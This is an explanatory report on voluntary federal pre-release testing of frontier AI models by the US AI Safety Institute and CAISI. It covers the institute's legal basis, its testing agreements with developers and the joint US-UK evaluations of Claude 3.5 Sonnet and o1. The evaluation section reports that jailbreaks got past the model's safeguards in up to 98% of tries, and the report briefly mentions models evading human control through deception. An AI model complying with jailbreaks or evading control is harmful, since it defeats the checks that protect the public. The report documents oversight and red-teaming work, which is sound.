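# Voluntary federal testing of frontier AI models: the US AI Safety Institute and its successor CAISI

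## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and what was it allowed to do?

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, and its job was to test the most capable AI models and write guidance for the companies that build them. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since fall 2026. This report calls it "the center" when discussing more than one of these periods.

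In August 2024 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily agreed to let the office test their new models before release. Since the office was founded, no federal law has required developers to submit models to it or to act on its findings, and most arguments about the office concern this lack of obligation.

### What there was to test

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, a general-purpose system that takes a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way, and its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. None of those would count as frontier models today. A rule about frontier models therefore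 has to either be updated as the models change or apply to any model with a certain property, such as the computing power used in training or the dangerous things the model can do.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. To test hacking ability, an evaluator might give the model software with a known flaw and count how often it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. For biology, the evaluator might ask the model the questions a novice would need answered to grow a pathogen, and have specialists grade the replies. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because better prompts or tools may bring out an ability that the first tester missed.

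Safeguards, which are separate from a model's capabilities, are the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Testers examine safeguards by trying to get around them. A very capable model is worrying when its safeguards are weak.

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders do this work before the developer releases the model to the public, while the developer can still strengthen a filter or delay the release. After release, anyone can use the model, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), nobody can recall it.

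In July 2024, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out to the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, that companies already have a commercial reason to make safe products. Kelly's main argument for a government role was that national security and public safety are core government functions and that the government has the relevant expertise. The defense and intelligence agencies know about cyberattacks, she said, and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Health know about biological risks. She added that laboratories and nonprofits were each producing their own standards and that somebody had to set a common one (CSIS transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024).

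Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), he compared the companies' red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) to throwing spaghetti at the wall, with every company making up its own version. He also explained that the companies were willing to be tested because they could then say they were not grading their own homework, and because an official test might help them if something went wrong and people sued.

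That second motive carries the risk that an official test will reassure the public more than it should. Reich recalled that he and his colleagues were "always at pains" to deny that they were a safety certification agency, since they ran a narrow range of tests on specific dangers and did not assess the ordinary uses of a model.

### From promises to an office

On July 21, 2023, before the institute existed, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, archived in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists security testing before release, partly by independent experts, protection of model weights, and public reports on what models can and cannot do.

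OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the full text, which is more limited than the fact sheet. Commitments about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that marked that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it means July 2023, these commitments cover nearly every later flagship model, but if it means the release date, they exclude any new model that only matches its rivals' best.

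In the commitments, the companies agreed to red-team their models, internally and externally, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves, and to work toward sharing information about risks with governments. A larger gap is that the text does not promise a government agency access to unreleased models. Yet Reich describes a bargain in which the companies would provide that access, and Kelly told Allen that she had commitments from all the leading developers to work with the institute on tests. Some understanding of this kind may well have existed alongside the published document, though Reich had no direct view of the negotiations. But the document does not specify when a company had to hand over a model, or on what terms.

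The companies intended their voluntary commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In the preamble, which appears in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that new laws and enforcement would have to follow.

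Three months later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order covered subjects from civil rights to the hiring of data scientists. Its central term for frontier models was "dual-use foundation model", which it defined as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which is reasonable because safeguards can fail.

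The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines to help developers red-team their own models, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and help make testing environments available. It also used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report to the government. Section 4.1, which contains NIST's main assignment, does not mention a safety institute or instruct NIST to test companies' models before release.

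Two days later, on November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute during the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* quotes her as saying it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) describes the institute as supporting the department's duties under the order, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. Reich described its purpose more narrowly, as mainly designing and running the tests that were part of the voluntary commitments.

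Britain had announced its own AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) shortly before. It is a government body with a similar job and, like its American counterpart, is not a regulator. At the summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo committed the US institute to a formal partnership with UK AISI, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*.

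The American office took some months to staff. On February 7, 2024, Raimondo named Kelly as director. Kelly was a lawyer on the White House National Economic Council who had helped write the executive order. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* also names Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on AI risk, as chief technology officer. Reich, who remembers being roughly the fifth person there, joined in April. Paul Christiano joined the same month and took charge of the tests. He was an inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

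NIST also assembled a consortium around the institute. It had more than 200 members when NIST announced it on February 8, 2024, and 280 by July. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined. Universities, civil society groups and state governments also joined. The members were to help with guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations and the labeling of AI-generated content. The companies whose models the institute hoped to test were therefore also advising it on how to test them, which was routine for NIST but would be awkward for a regulator.

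### Inside a measurement agency

NIST keeps the national standards of measurement and works with industry on voluntary technical standards. The functions Congress gave it in 15 U.S.C. 272 include developing methods for testing "materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems", advising government and industry on technical problems, and entering into cooperative research arrangements. Those powers are broad enough to cover an office that evaluates AI models with the developer's consent.

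The list gives NIST no power to license a product, enter a company's premises, demand its records or fine it. NIST may certify measuring apparatus and reference materials, and it may cooperate with the states on their methods of inspecting weights and measures. An office inside NIST would be unlikely to have more power over companies than NIST itself unless Congress granted it.

Kelly treated this as an advantage. She told Allen that the institute was not "a regulatory organization" partly because frontier models were so new and changed so fast that it had to be nimble. Her argument has some merit, since an agency that writes regulations usually has to propose them, take comments and defend them in court, while NIST can revise a guidance document whenever the science changes. Engineers may also speak more freely to a scientist who cannot penalize their employer. NIST had also had success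 with a voluntary guide, its AI Risk Management Framework, which Kelly said people around the world were using.

The drawback is that everything depends on the company's cooperation. Kelly spoke at the same event of companies showing "what's under the hood" of their next models, but Communications Daily (2024) noted that the institute could only encourage them to do so. Following the institute's written advice was also voluntary. In late July 2024 it released a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices for keeping attackers and weapon makers from using models.

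### What the institute rested on

Binding authority is the legal power to require an action, such as submitting a model or delaying its release, and to penalize refusal. Whether an office has this power depends on the kind of legal instrument it is based on.

A statute is an act of Congress that can place duties on private companies and set penalties for breaking them. It stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a statute. It has the force of law but cannot go further than the statute allows. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but it reaches private companies only where Congress has already granted the power, so Biden needed the Defense Production Act for the reporting duty. A later president can cancel an executive order without Congress. A voluntary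 agreement lasts as long as the parties keep to it, unless they make it an enforceable contract.

US AISI was based on an executive order and voluntary commitments. No statute created it, and no regulation required developers to deal with it. NIST's wider work on AI had a firmer legal basis. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, Congress directed the agency in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to develop standards and a risk framework for trustworthy AI. There was also no other federal AI regulator to back the institute. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had still not enacted a law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI.

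This left the institute without the power to compel companies or any guarantee of its own survival. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warns that because an administrative decision inside a department had created the office, another could change its scope or close it. That concern was fair, given that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

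On July 29, 2024, the Federation of American Scientists (2024), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association, sent the Senate Commerce Committee a letter from 50 groups asking Congress to write the institute into law. One reason they gave was that companies of all sizes would keep a voice in the standards. Such a law would have made the institute more durable but would not, on its own, have given it any power over developers.

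When Kelly spoke at CSIS two days later, Apple, Adobe, IBM and Nvidia had joined the voluntary commitments, and she expected testing to begin in the coming months. The institute had not yet signed an agreement with any developer on when it would get access to new models.

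## What did the companies promise in the testing agreements?

On August 29, 2024, NIST announced that US AISI had signed separate memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with OpenAI and Anthropic. An MOU is a written statement of how two parties intend to work together, and courts do not normally enforce it. NIST did not release the texts, so outsiders had to rely on what the agency and the companies announced.

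### The terms of August 2024

The main term was access to models. NIST wrote in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that each memorandum "establishes the framework for" the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. This is looser than a promise to hand over every important model, since a framework could be a detailed schedule or just an understanding that the two sides will talk before each launch.

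NIST also did not define "major new models". A developer may update a model after release so that it can run code or browse the web. Such an update can matter more for safety than the release of a new model, because a model that can run code can test an attack and correct it if it fails. It is unclear from the public terms whether such an update counts as a major new model, and whether the company or the institute decides.

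Access after release is useful too. Testers who see a model before release often get an unfinished version, because the developer keeps training it and adjusting its filters until launch. Testing the finished product shows whether the early results still hold. It can also cover the new ways around safeguards that users keep finding once a model is public.

The 2024 announcement defined access in relation to a model's public release and did not mention models used internally. Companies use some models internally for months before selling them, and they never sell a few others. An internal model can still be stolen, or cause damage if it has access to the company's own systems.

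It did not specify the kind of access either, which can limit what a test finds. At the lowest level, the evaluator sends questions over the internet and reads the answers, as a paying customer would. With more access, the evaluator might read the model's intermediate reasoning, retrain the model on new examples, or work with a version that has not learned to refuse. At the highest level, the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights. An evaluator with only the lowest level of access could easily underestimate what a model can do.

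The second term was joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to mitigate those risks. This was sensible to include in 2024, when there was no agreed way to measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It also made the agreements partly about science, so an evaluation could count as a success if it improved the test, even if it changed nothing about the model.

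Third, NIST wrote that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on potential safety improvements, in close collaboration with UK AISI. The American and British governments had signed their own MOU that April to work together on testing. NIST did not announce any commitment by the companies to answer the feedback or act on it.

A NIST spokesperson said the agency was not sharing the memorandums because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. This is plausible for any passages that name an unreleased product or explain how a company protects its weights, which would interest competitors and thieves. Disclosing how many days the testers get or who may read their results seems less likely to cause commercial harm, and NIST could have blacked out the sensitive passages and published the rest. The British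 government later published MOUs it had signed with both companies, though those dealt mostly with the use of AI in public services and the economy.

### What an MOU binds a party to

To decide whether a document is binding, whatever its title, an American court would look at whether the parties meant to be bound, whether the terms are definite enough to enforce, and whether each side gave something in return for the other's promise. Agencies usually write their MOUs to be non-binding. A typical MOU includes clauses stating that it creates no legal obligations, commits no money, and can be ended by either side after giving notice. The 2024 MOUs probably contain similar clauses, but this is an inference from general practice.

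If so, OpenAI could have released its next model without showing it to the institute, and the government would have had no claim against the company. The government would have been just as free to decline to test a model, take too long to test it, or ask for new terms after an election.

Whatever the MOU contains, federal law gives a developer some assurance that the institute will keep its secrets, even without a binding contract. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold such information from people who request it.

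A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is more formal. Congress created CRADAs in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 so that government laboratories could do research with companies, and the rules are in 15 U.S.C. 3710a. Both the laboratory and its partner can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but only the partner can contribute money.

The statute also sets rules for inventions and confidentiality. If laboratory staff invent something under the agreement, the partner has the option of an exclusive license in a field agreed beforehand, and the government keeps the right to use the invention. The laboratory may not disclose the partner's trade secrets. It may keep results of the joint work confidential for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets had the partner produced them alone. Courts have treated CRADAs as contracts,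 so a partner can sue over a breach.

The center uses both CRADAs and MOUs. Organizations that joined NIST's AI consortium generally had to sign a CRADA, so a company could have a CRADA for its work on guidelines and an MOU for the testing of its models. As CAISI, the center also signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for secure computation between organizations (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). Such software could make testing easier. The developer does not want to give away its weights, and the evaluator does not want to reveal its questions, because a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass. In principle, privacy-preserving methods can let the test run without either side seeing what the other wants to hide. The work with OpenMined may produce inventions, so a CRADA suits it.

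Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with OpenAI and Anthropic would not have turned voluntary testing into regulation. Like a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a CRADA needs the company's consent, and it usually lets either party leave on notice. It obliges the company to do only what it agreed to in the statement of work. A strict MOU that both sides honored would protect the public more than a vague CRADA.

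### What nobody promised

The public statements do not mention a minimum testing time. Evaluators need days or weeks to connect their tools, work out how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model, and check surprising results. If they get the model shortly before launch, they may have to run the quickest tests to set up, and they can then learn little from a low score. The executive order of June 2026 (EO 14409) mentions a period of up to 30 days, but that is a maximum and is part of a separate voluntary framework.

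The public terms don't require developers to fix what the testers find. If the testers show that a model gives a novice working instructions for an attack on a water utility, they can tell the developer and suggest a remedy. The developer can accept it, choose a cheaper one, or decide that the risk is tolerable.

The agreements also do not require either side to publish anything. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers, and engineers may be franker if their admissions will not appear in the press. But neither side promised even a short notice saying which model the institute had tested and for how many days. Without that notice, customers cannot distinguish a model that did well in testing from one that the institute never tested.

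The agreements also gave the institute no right to delay a release. This is their clearest difference from a licensing system like the one for new drugs, in which the maker has to wait for the regulator's approval. OpenAI or Anthropic could launch a model while the tests were still running, or after the institute had advised against it.

No one announced a penalty for leaving the agreements. A company that withdrew openly would face bad publicity and perhaps angry officials, which would matter to a business that sells to the government. It would risk less by staying in the program and sending its models later and later, or sending only the less worrying ones, because outsiders would have no published schedule to compare this with.

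The agreements still have some value despite these gaps. They gave the institute a named procedure with two of the leading developers, where before August 2024 it had only general assurances that developers would cooperate. A company that expects to deal with the same officials for years also has reasons to behave well beyond the contract. But those reasons are weakest when a launch is worth billions of dollars and a competitor is about to release its own model, which is also when an outside test would be most useful.

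### Why they signed, and why then

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was happy to have an agreement for "pre-release testing of our future models". He thought it "important that this happens at a national level" and added that the United States had to keep leading, Nextgov/FCW reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the institute had broad expertise and that its tests would help the company find and reduce risks before it deployed a model widely.

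Clark's reason is credible for at least some of the tests. A private company cannot easily tell whether its model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct and dangerous, because much of the knowledge needed to grade them is secret. The companies could also have had the motives that Reich described from inside the institute, which were praise from an independent tester and some protection in a lawsuit.

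Altman's phrase about a national level is the one that can be read less charitably, because of what was happening in California. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the agreements amid a growing push to regulate catastrophic AI risks and gave the state's controversial AI bill, Senate Bill 1047, as the example. The California Assembly passed the bill on August 28, the day before NIST announced the agreements, and the state Senate gave its final approval on August 29.

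The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety protocol, to be able to shut the model down, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued over violations. OpenAI had opposed the bill in a letter on August 21, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models.

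A skeptic can therefore see the MOU as a way to make that argument look stronger. If a federal office was already testing the models, a governor considering a veto could say that the problem was being handled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he cited the guidance the US AI Safety Institute was writing, but not the testing agreements.

The timing of the MOUs is weaker evidence than it seems that the companies signed them to help defeat SB 1047. Altman had posted at the beginning of August that OpenAI was working with the institute on an agreement about early access, so the negotiations had begun weeks before the final votes. The theory also doesn't fit Anthropic, the other signer, very well. On the same day that OpenAI objected to the bill, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

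The stronger criticism, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that having the agreements was a poor reason to do without the bill. SB 1047 would have created legal duties and penalties but no government testing before release, while the MOUs provided for government testing but, as far as anyone outside could tell, no duties or penalties.

### The agreements of May 2026

For more than a year and a half, the center announced no further pre-deployment testing agreements with major developers. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement came a day after news reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called it a sharp change for an administration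 that had put rapid innovation first.

NIST wrote that the center had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's AI strategy. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The original memorandums of understanding had survived the revocation of Biden's executive order because they rested on the parties' consent, which also allowed a new administration to renegotiate them. The public learned of the changes only after they had been made.

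The basic terms were the same. The center evaluates models before their release and again afterward, and does research with the developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. This figure appears to include evaluations of models already on the market, so it probably overstates how many models the center tested before release.

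NIST wrote that developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that it can thoroughly evaluate capabilities and risks related to national security. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that request, but not whether the model could have written the program. That ability matters because an attacker may later defeat the safeguard. Evaluators can measure it directly in an unguarded version, then test the guarded version to see how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

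NIST said this happens "frequently" but did not present it as an obligation. Developers have some reason to be careful, because a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would want to steal a frontier model that lacks safeguards. The announcement did not explain how the center protects these versions or how long it keeps them.

Evaluators from other government agencies can now join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that the center convenes to work on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This allows better tests, since some of the right questions about weapons or military hacking are secret. But it may also make the results harder to use, because an engineer without a security clearance may learn that the model failed and not be allowed to see how.

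The stated purposes had changed too. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks and ways to mitigate them. In 2026 it wrote about national security, "voluntary product improvements", and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and international competition in AI. A test can serve the last of these aims even if the developer changes nothing, because officials still learn what the newest models can do. NIST also called the improvements "voluntary", which makes clear that the companies had not accepted a duty to make them.

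Microsoft gave the fullest account of a company's side. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it argued, much as Kelly had, that tests for national security and large-scale public safety risks need the government's expertise. It planned to work with the center on adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse it, and compared them to stress tests of airbags and brakes. Microsoft and the center would build shared datasets and procedures so that other evaluators could repeat the tests.

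Microsoft signed a separate agreement with UK AISI at the same time. It covers methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations, a subject not on the American list. NIST's May 2026 announcement did not mention UK AISI, although the 2024 terms expressly gave it a role in the feedback.

Microsoft went a little further than NIST on two of the missing promises. It wrote that it would apply what it learned directly to how it designs, tests and deploys its systems, and share what it learned as the partnerships progressed. Neither statement includes a deadline or any detail. Microsoft could keep both by publishing a paper on testing methods, without disclosing any findings about its models.

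The table compares the announced terms.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; OpenAI and Anthropic under renegotiated MOUs |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Evaluations before release, assessments after it |
| Safeguards on the tested model | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" reduce or remove them |
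| Stated focus | Capabilities, safety risks and their mitigation | National security, AI security, international competition |
| Other participants | UK AISI, on feedback | Evaluators from other US agencies, with classified testing possible |
| Response to findings | Institute plans to suggest safety improvements | "Voluntary product improvements" |
| Minimum time, duty to publish, right to delay, penalty for leaving | None announced | None announced |

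### Who has not signed

After May 2026, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to submit its most capable models for review, and the administration had been pressing it by email to do so, according to a New York Times report summarized in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc called the reviews voluntary "at least in name". That description is fair, because repeated requests from the White House are hard for a large company to ignore even when no law requires it to comply.

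Meta hoped to sign the agreement soon, once it had worked through the remaining details, Hale reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026). It did not say what those details were. Staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were due to meet the president's advisers on August 4 to discuss voluntary safety testing, as concern grew over AI agents acting out of control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026).

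Whether Meta can be called the last holdout depends on who counts as a major developer. The five companies named in NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements do not include Amazon, which made the 2023 voluntary commitments and builds its own models, or Nvidia, which publishes models as well as selling chips. Chinese developers are also outside the arrangement. The center can test a Chinese model without permission if the developer has published the weights, as it has done with DeepSeek, but it has to wait for the release.

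Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Meta and Nvidia joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in signing a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in late September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump. That pact is about independent audits and companies' internal controls. A company could meet a commitment to independent audits by hiring a private firm, so signing the pact is no evidence that it has agreed to send unreleased models to the center. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not among the signers Duball named.

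## What did the joint tests with the United Kingdom examine and find?

In late 2024 US AISI and UK AISI published joint evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which they had tested before release. The models are long out of date, but the evaluations still show what government testers do with early access to a model and how much they can conclude from it.

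Anthropic released the new Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their results on November 19, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the results followed on December 18, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Both developers saw findings before launch but customers did not, although Anthropic told customers in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* that the two institutes and the nonprofit evaluator METR had tested Sonnet.

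The institutes said only that they tested each model for a "limited period." NIST announced its agreement with Anthropic 54 days before Sonnet's release, so if access began after the announcement, the testers had less than eight weeks with that model, and probably much less.

### How the testers worked

Some of the tests were exams, mostly multiple-choice questions with a known answer. In others the model worked as an agent, using the testers' software to act on a computer. The software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model replied with its next action, such as a command to run. The software ran the command on an isolated machine, added the result to the record and sent the model the updated record. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

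An unfamiliar model can fail a task for trivial reasons, so staff first ran a practice set, read the logs, and adjusted the prompts and tools before the full test. Some problems remained. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described cases where the model found the right answer to a hacking challenge but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. UK AISI's staff found these cases by hand and counted them as correct.

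For hacking, the main measure was Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. The measure is appropriate when an attacker can tell whether an attempt worked and can easily try again, but it overstates what the model could achieve if the first failure would set off an alarm.

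The institutes also ran the same tests on models that were already on sale. For Sonnet, these were its predecessor from June 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. The comparison matters because a new model adds less risk if anyone can already buy an equally capable one. It somewhat favored the two Sonnets, since the testers had tuned their software mainly for those models. They did this deliberately, to be more likely to notice if the new model was unusually dangerous.

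### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Sonnet evaluation covered hacking, biology, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests.

To test hacking ability, UK AISI used 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Fifteen came from a public competition. Experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32 privately, which made it less likely that the answers were in the model's training data. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. The lowest rating used was "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten.

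The new Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks, compared with 82% for the old Sonnet and 52% for GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice tasks, their scores were 36%, 29% and zero, respectively. All the models failed three tasks that reviewers had rated at practitioner level or above. The institute's scale went up to the skills of a well-resourced nation state, but the institute had no tasks for the top two levels.

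US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The new Sonnet solved 32.5% of them and the best older model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. Cybench also records how long the fastest human team took on each challenge, and none of the models solved any of the 16 that took more than 75 minutes.

Only the American biology results are public, because UK AISI chose not to publish its own. US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory work that includes scores from PhD-level scientists. Sonnet did significantly worse than the scientists at planning how to clone DNA, fixing laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and roughly matched them at reading tables. It did slightly better than they did on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use sequence-analysis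 software.

An evaluator who had only asked the model questions, without giving it the software, would have placed it below the experts on sequences. That would have underestimated what the model could do for a real user, who could easily have given it the same free tools. The biology test left out the most worrying subject. The institutes acknowledged that it measured help with ordinary research and did not examine knowledge of biological weapons or other plainly dangerous work.

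In the third group of tests, the institutes examined whether the model could speed up programming and AI research, partly because even a harmless model might help someone build a harmful specialized one. US AISI gave it nine problems in which an agent has to make a machine-learning model better or faster. On a scale where zero is a simple starting solution and 100% is the best human result, Sonnet averaged 57% and the best older model 48%. UK AISI found success rates of 66% on software engineering and 47% on general reasoning, compared with 64% and 35% for the best older models.

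The safeguards performed poorly. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and variants of them led Sonnet to comply with most harmful requests in every category tested. UK AISI reused an attack it had developed against the old Sonnet, without changing it, and the new model complied with 78% of a set of harmful requests on the first try and 98% within five tries. The attack barely affected the quality of the model's answers to difficult science questions, so an attacker would have lost little capability by using it.

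US AISI and UK AISI noted that these results were in line with earlier research on other companies' systems. They tested only the defenses built into the model, not how well Anthropic caught people who misused it and closed their accounts. UK AISI still concluded that the safeguards it evaluated would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious requests.

The results suggest that Sonnet's limited abilities reduced the danger more than its refusals did. This is a concern for its developer, whose next model will be more capable. The institutes did not draw this conclusion themselves, and they warned readers not to treat the results as evidence of whether the model was safe to release.

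### What a score of 36% says about risk

NIST's summary page reported that Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, against 29% for the best older model. There were only 14 tasks, so Sonnet solved five and the older model solved four. A difference of one task is weak evidence that Sonnet is better at this kind of work.

The institutes showed the uncertainty in their scores with the standard error, which for a set of tasks like this is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Sonnet scored 36% on 14 tasks, so its standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 14), or about 13 percentage points. The older model scored 29%, with a standard error of about 12 points. The gap between the models is only 7 points, so a different choice of 14 tasks could easily have reversed their order.

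The standard error does not cover changes in the test itself. When UK AISI tested Sonnet again a month later as a comparison for o1, Sonnet solved 46% of 13 apprentice tasks, according to the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). That was ten points higher than in the first test, a larger difference than the gap between the two models in November. The first test used a pre-release version of Sonnet, which may have differed slightly from the released one, but most of the rise probably came from changes in the tasks and the software around the model.

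The 36% result showed that a model working alone, with very little instruction, could sometimes do things that reviewers associated with a year or more of professional experience. Anyone with access to the model could have used that ability. The result also showed no clear improvement over a model that had been on sale since June, which is relevant to a decision about release.

The result did not show that Sonnet could do an apprentice's job. UK AISI cautioned that the tasks might not reflect how apprentices really work. A capture-the-flag challenge has a solution that someone has checked, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable flaw or face people trying to stop the attack.

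The nine failures also did not prove that the model could not do those tasks. The institutes spent much less on each attempt than a human expert would have cost, and UK AISI tried only one agent design. To find out whether better support would help, UK AISI's experts gave Sonnet hints or corrections as it worked on three tasks it had failed. On one apprentice-level task, an expert supplied the right strategy and the outline of the code, and the model still could not finish. This exercise is much better evidence of a real limit than the automated score, but it covered only three tasks.

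The most direct evidence about risk would come from an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. The institutes recommended such studies for later work. Uplift studies take far longer to organize than automated tests, and a short period of access before launch leaves little time for them.

### OpenAI's o1

The o1 evaluation used many of the same tests and added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. It covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The version OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so customers would have learned little about the product from a test of its refusals.

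US AISI also had more help from other agencies. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Elizabeth Kelly had promised government expertise that she argued the companies lacked, and this was an early example of it, although the tests themselves still used public questions.

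The table gives the main scores from both evaluations. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models.

| Test | Sonnet | Best other, Nov. 2024 | o1 | Best other, Dec. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: non-expert hacking tasks | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI: apprentice hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
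| US AISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
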